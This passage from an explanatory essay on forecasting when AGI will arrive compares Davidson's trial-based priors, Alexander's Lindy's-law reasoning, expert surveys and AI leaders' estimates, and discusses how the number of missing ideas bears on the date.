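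chance of success in the next m trials = m / (k − 1 + n + m).

Davidson counted trials from 1956, when the field held its founding conference at Dartmouth College. He preferred a first-trial chance of about 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. If each calendar year is one trial, 70 have failed, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 percent.

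The forecast changes a lot if each trial is a fixed amount of research. If research effort grows by 10 percent a year, the next ten years will contain about 1.6 times as much research as all the years before. If we divide past research into 70 equal trials and keep the first-trial chance at 1 in 300, the next decade will contain about 112 trials and have a 23 percent chance of success. Davidson combined several ways of counting trials, including some based on compute, and his central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

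That figure is low partly because Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI already was. He meant it as a starting point for forecasters to update on other evidence. For instance, if systems as good as those of 2026 were ten times as likely to exist in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, his 8 percent would become 47 percent. Forecasters would then disagree mostly about the factor of ten. Someone who thinks AI is progressing steadily without gaining an essential ability would use a much smaller factor.

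The method also treats AGI as a single success that could come on any trial, so it gives the same forecast whether one idea is missing or five. It is most useful as a check on people who are confident that their list of missing ideas is complete.

### Alexander and Lindy's law

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a simpler rule called Lindy's law, under which something that has lasted T years will typically last about another T. Alexander applies it to the time since the last big idea. The chance that the next one arrives within t years is

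t / (T + t).

This reaches 25 percent when t is a third of T, and 50 percent when t equals T. Alexander calculates the wait for an idea as large as the Transformer and for one as large as deep learning. The last row of the table extends his method to the newest item on his list.

| Last idea of this size | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
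| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI requires another idea as big as the Transformer should see a 25 percent chance of getting it within three years. He points out that people who expect language models to become AGI predict about the same timeline. His conclusion is valuable because it needs few assumptions, and it is a good answer to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm means AGI won't arrive in their lifetime.

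But the rule has a very long tail. If T is nine years, there is still a 10 percent chance of waiting more than 81 years. The forecast also depends on the starting date, as the table shows, and the forecaster has to judge how large the missing idea is before choosing a row.

Lindy's law is Davidson's formula with k set to 1. The two methods give such different answers because Davidson starts with a strong expectation that success is rare, while Alexander starts with no such expectation and resets the clock after each big idea. Resetting the clock is reasonable for estimating how often AI research produces big ideas, but less reasonable for estimating how soon researchers will find a particular idea they have been missing since 1956.

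If AGI needs more than one idea, the chance falls quickly. When the same unknown rate applies to every idea, the chance of getting j ideas within t years is (t / (T + t))^j. For ideas as big as the Transformer, the chances over ten years are:

| Ideas missing | Known rate of one every 5 years | Lindy's law, 9 years since the last |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 53% |
| Two | 59% | 28% |
| Three | 32% | 15% |

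Alexander considers the objection that the easy ideas come first, so the next one should take longer. He replies that fields also gain researchers, that the two effects usually cancel, and that AI has gained researchers unusually fast. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. Figures from Bloom and colleagues give him some support. If a field's research productivity falls no faster than that of the US economy, and its workforce doubles more often than every 13 years, it should find ideas at least as fast as before.

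His own list fits the rule less well. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of the next landmark by 1985. That landmark, deep learning, came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a probability of about 21 percent, so the case doesn't refute the rule, but it does show that "upper bound" is too strong. The gaps have been much shorter since 2010, although lists of landmarks tend to be crowded near the end because people still remember the recent ones.

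### What experts expect

In March 2025, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In *Beyond big models*, Brodsky describes the result as a belief that deep learning alone isn't enough, but the question was about scaling, and someone could reject scaling alone and still expect AGI from refinements to deep learning. The result also gives no dates for AGI, and the survey came before the systems of 2026. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the association, told Brodsky that models could solve Olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic, an example that is already out of date.

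In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the answer to the same question was 2060. The 13-year shift in one year shows that the forecast reflects the mood of the field as well as the distance to AGI.

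The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI: AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Headlines tend to drop that assumption, but including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to roughly 40 percent (50 percent of 80 percent). The institute has also warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

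Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports three estimates from Hassabis. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years, adding that he was "updating nearer and nearer". The middle of his range moved about four years closer in ten months. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, which is a reason to discount it a little.

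Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent in late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported. The increase followed the Riemann proof and other scientific results, some of which nobody had independently checked. Inc. Russia's wording leaves unclear whether "by 2028" means by the start or the end of that year, a large difference for a forecast this short. Going from 50 to 65 percent implies that Legg found the new evidence about 1.9 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. That is a fairly modest update after a proof of the most famous problem in mathematics, but it is reasonable because mathematics is far from the full range of intellectual work.

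None of these people has a track record on this question, because AGI can arrive only once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, cites a 2012 review by Armstrong and Sotala, who concluded that experts would probably do badly at this kind of prediction because they get no feedback. Past forecasts have a mixed record. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* reports that in 1957 Herbert Simon expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". But when Donald Michie surveyed experts in 1973, their most common answer for adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years, which was correct by most definitions.

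MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* argues that scientists have been much better at saying whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when a breakthrough will allow it to be built. MIRI therefore gives a wide forecast. It would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

### Why the number of ideas doesn't fix the date

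Hassabis is the clearest example of someone who thinks new ideas may be needed and still expects AGI soon. In an April 2026 interview, he listed continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. If he still thinks one or two breakthroughs are missing, then to see a 50 percent chance of having them within two and a half years, he must expect breakthroughs to come on average about every 3.6 years if one is missing, or every 1.5 years if two are. Neither figure includes time for scaling.

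A breakthrough every year and a half would be much faster than the recent average on Alexander's list, but it isn't absurd. Several groups may be working on both problems at once, agents may be speeding up the work, or one of the ideas may already be published but lack backing. Hassabis can also see unpublished research at Google DeepMind, though outsiders can't check whether that is why his estimate changed.

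A forecaster who thinks three ideas are missing can be more optimistic than one who thinks only one is. If breakthroughs come every two years on average, the chance of getting three within ten years is 88 percent, slightly higher than the 86 percent chance of getting one in that time if they come every five years. People who think the missing ideas are deep usually also think they are rare, so the two beliefs tend to shift a forecast in the same direction.

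The opposite combination, in which AGI needs no new idea but arrives late, is less common but just as consistent. Suppose present methods would produce AGI with a million times more effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. At the combined growth rate of 11.6 times a year, that would take under six years. If shortages of money, electricity or chips stopped compute from growing, while methods kept improving by 2.83 times a year, it would take 13 years. A trillionfold increase would take 11 years at the combined rate and 27 years if only methods improved.

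Methods would probably improve more slowly without more compute for experiments, so even 27 years might be too short. A forecaster could also think that current methods will soon match people at every task in a laboratory test, but that businesses will need decades to make them reliable enough to replace workers. Whether that is an early or late forecast for AGI depends on how AGI is defined.
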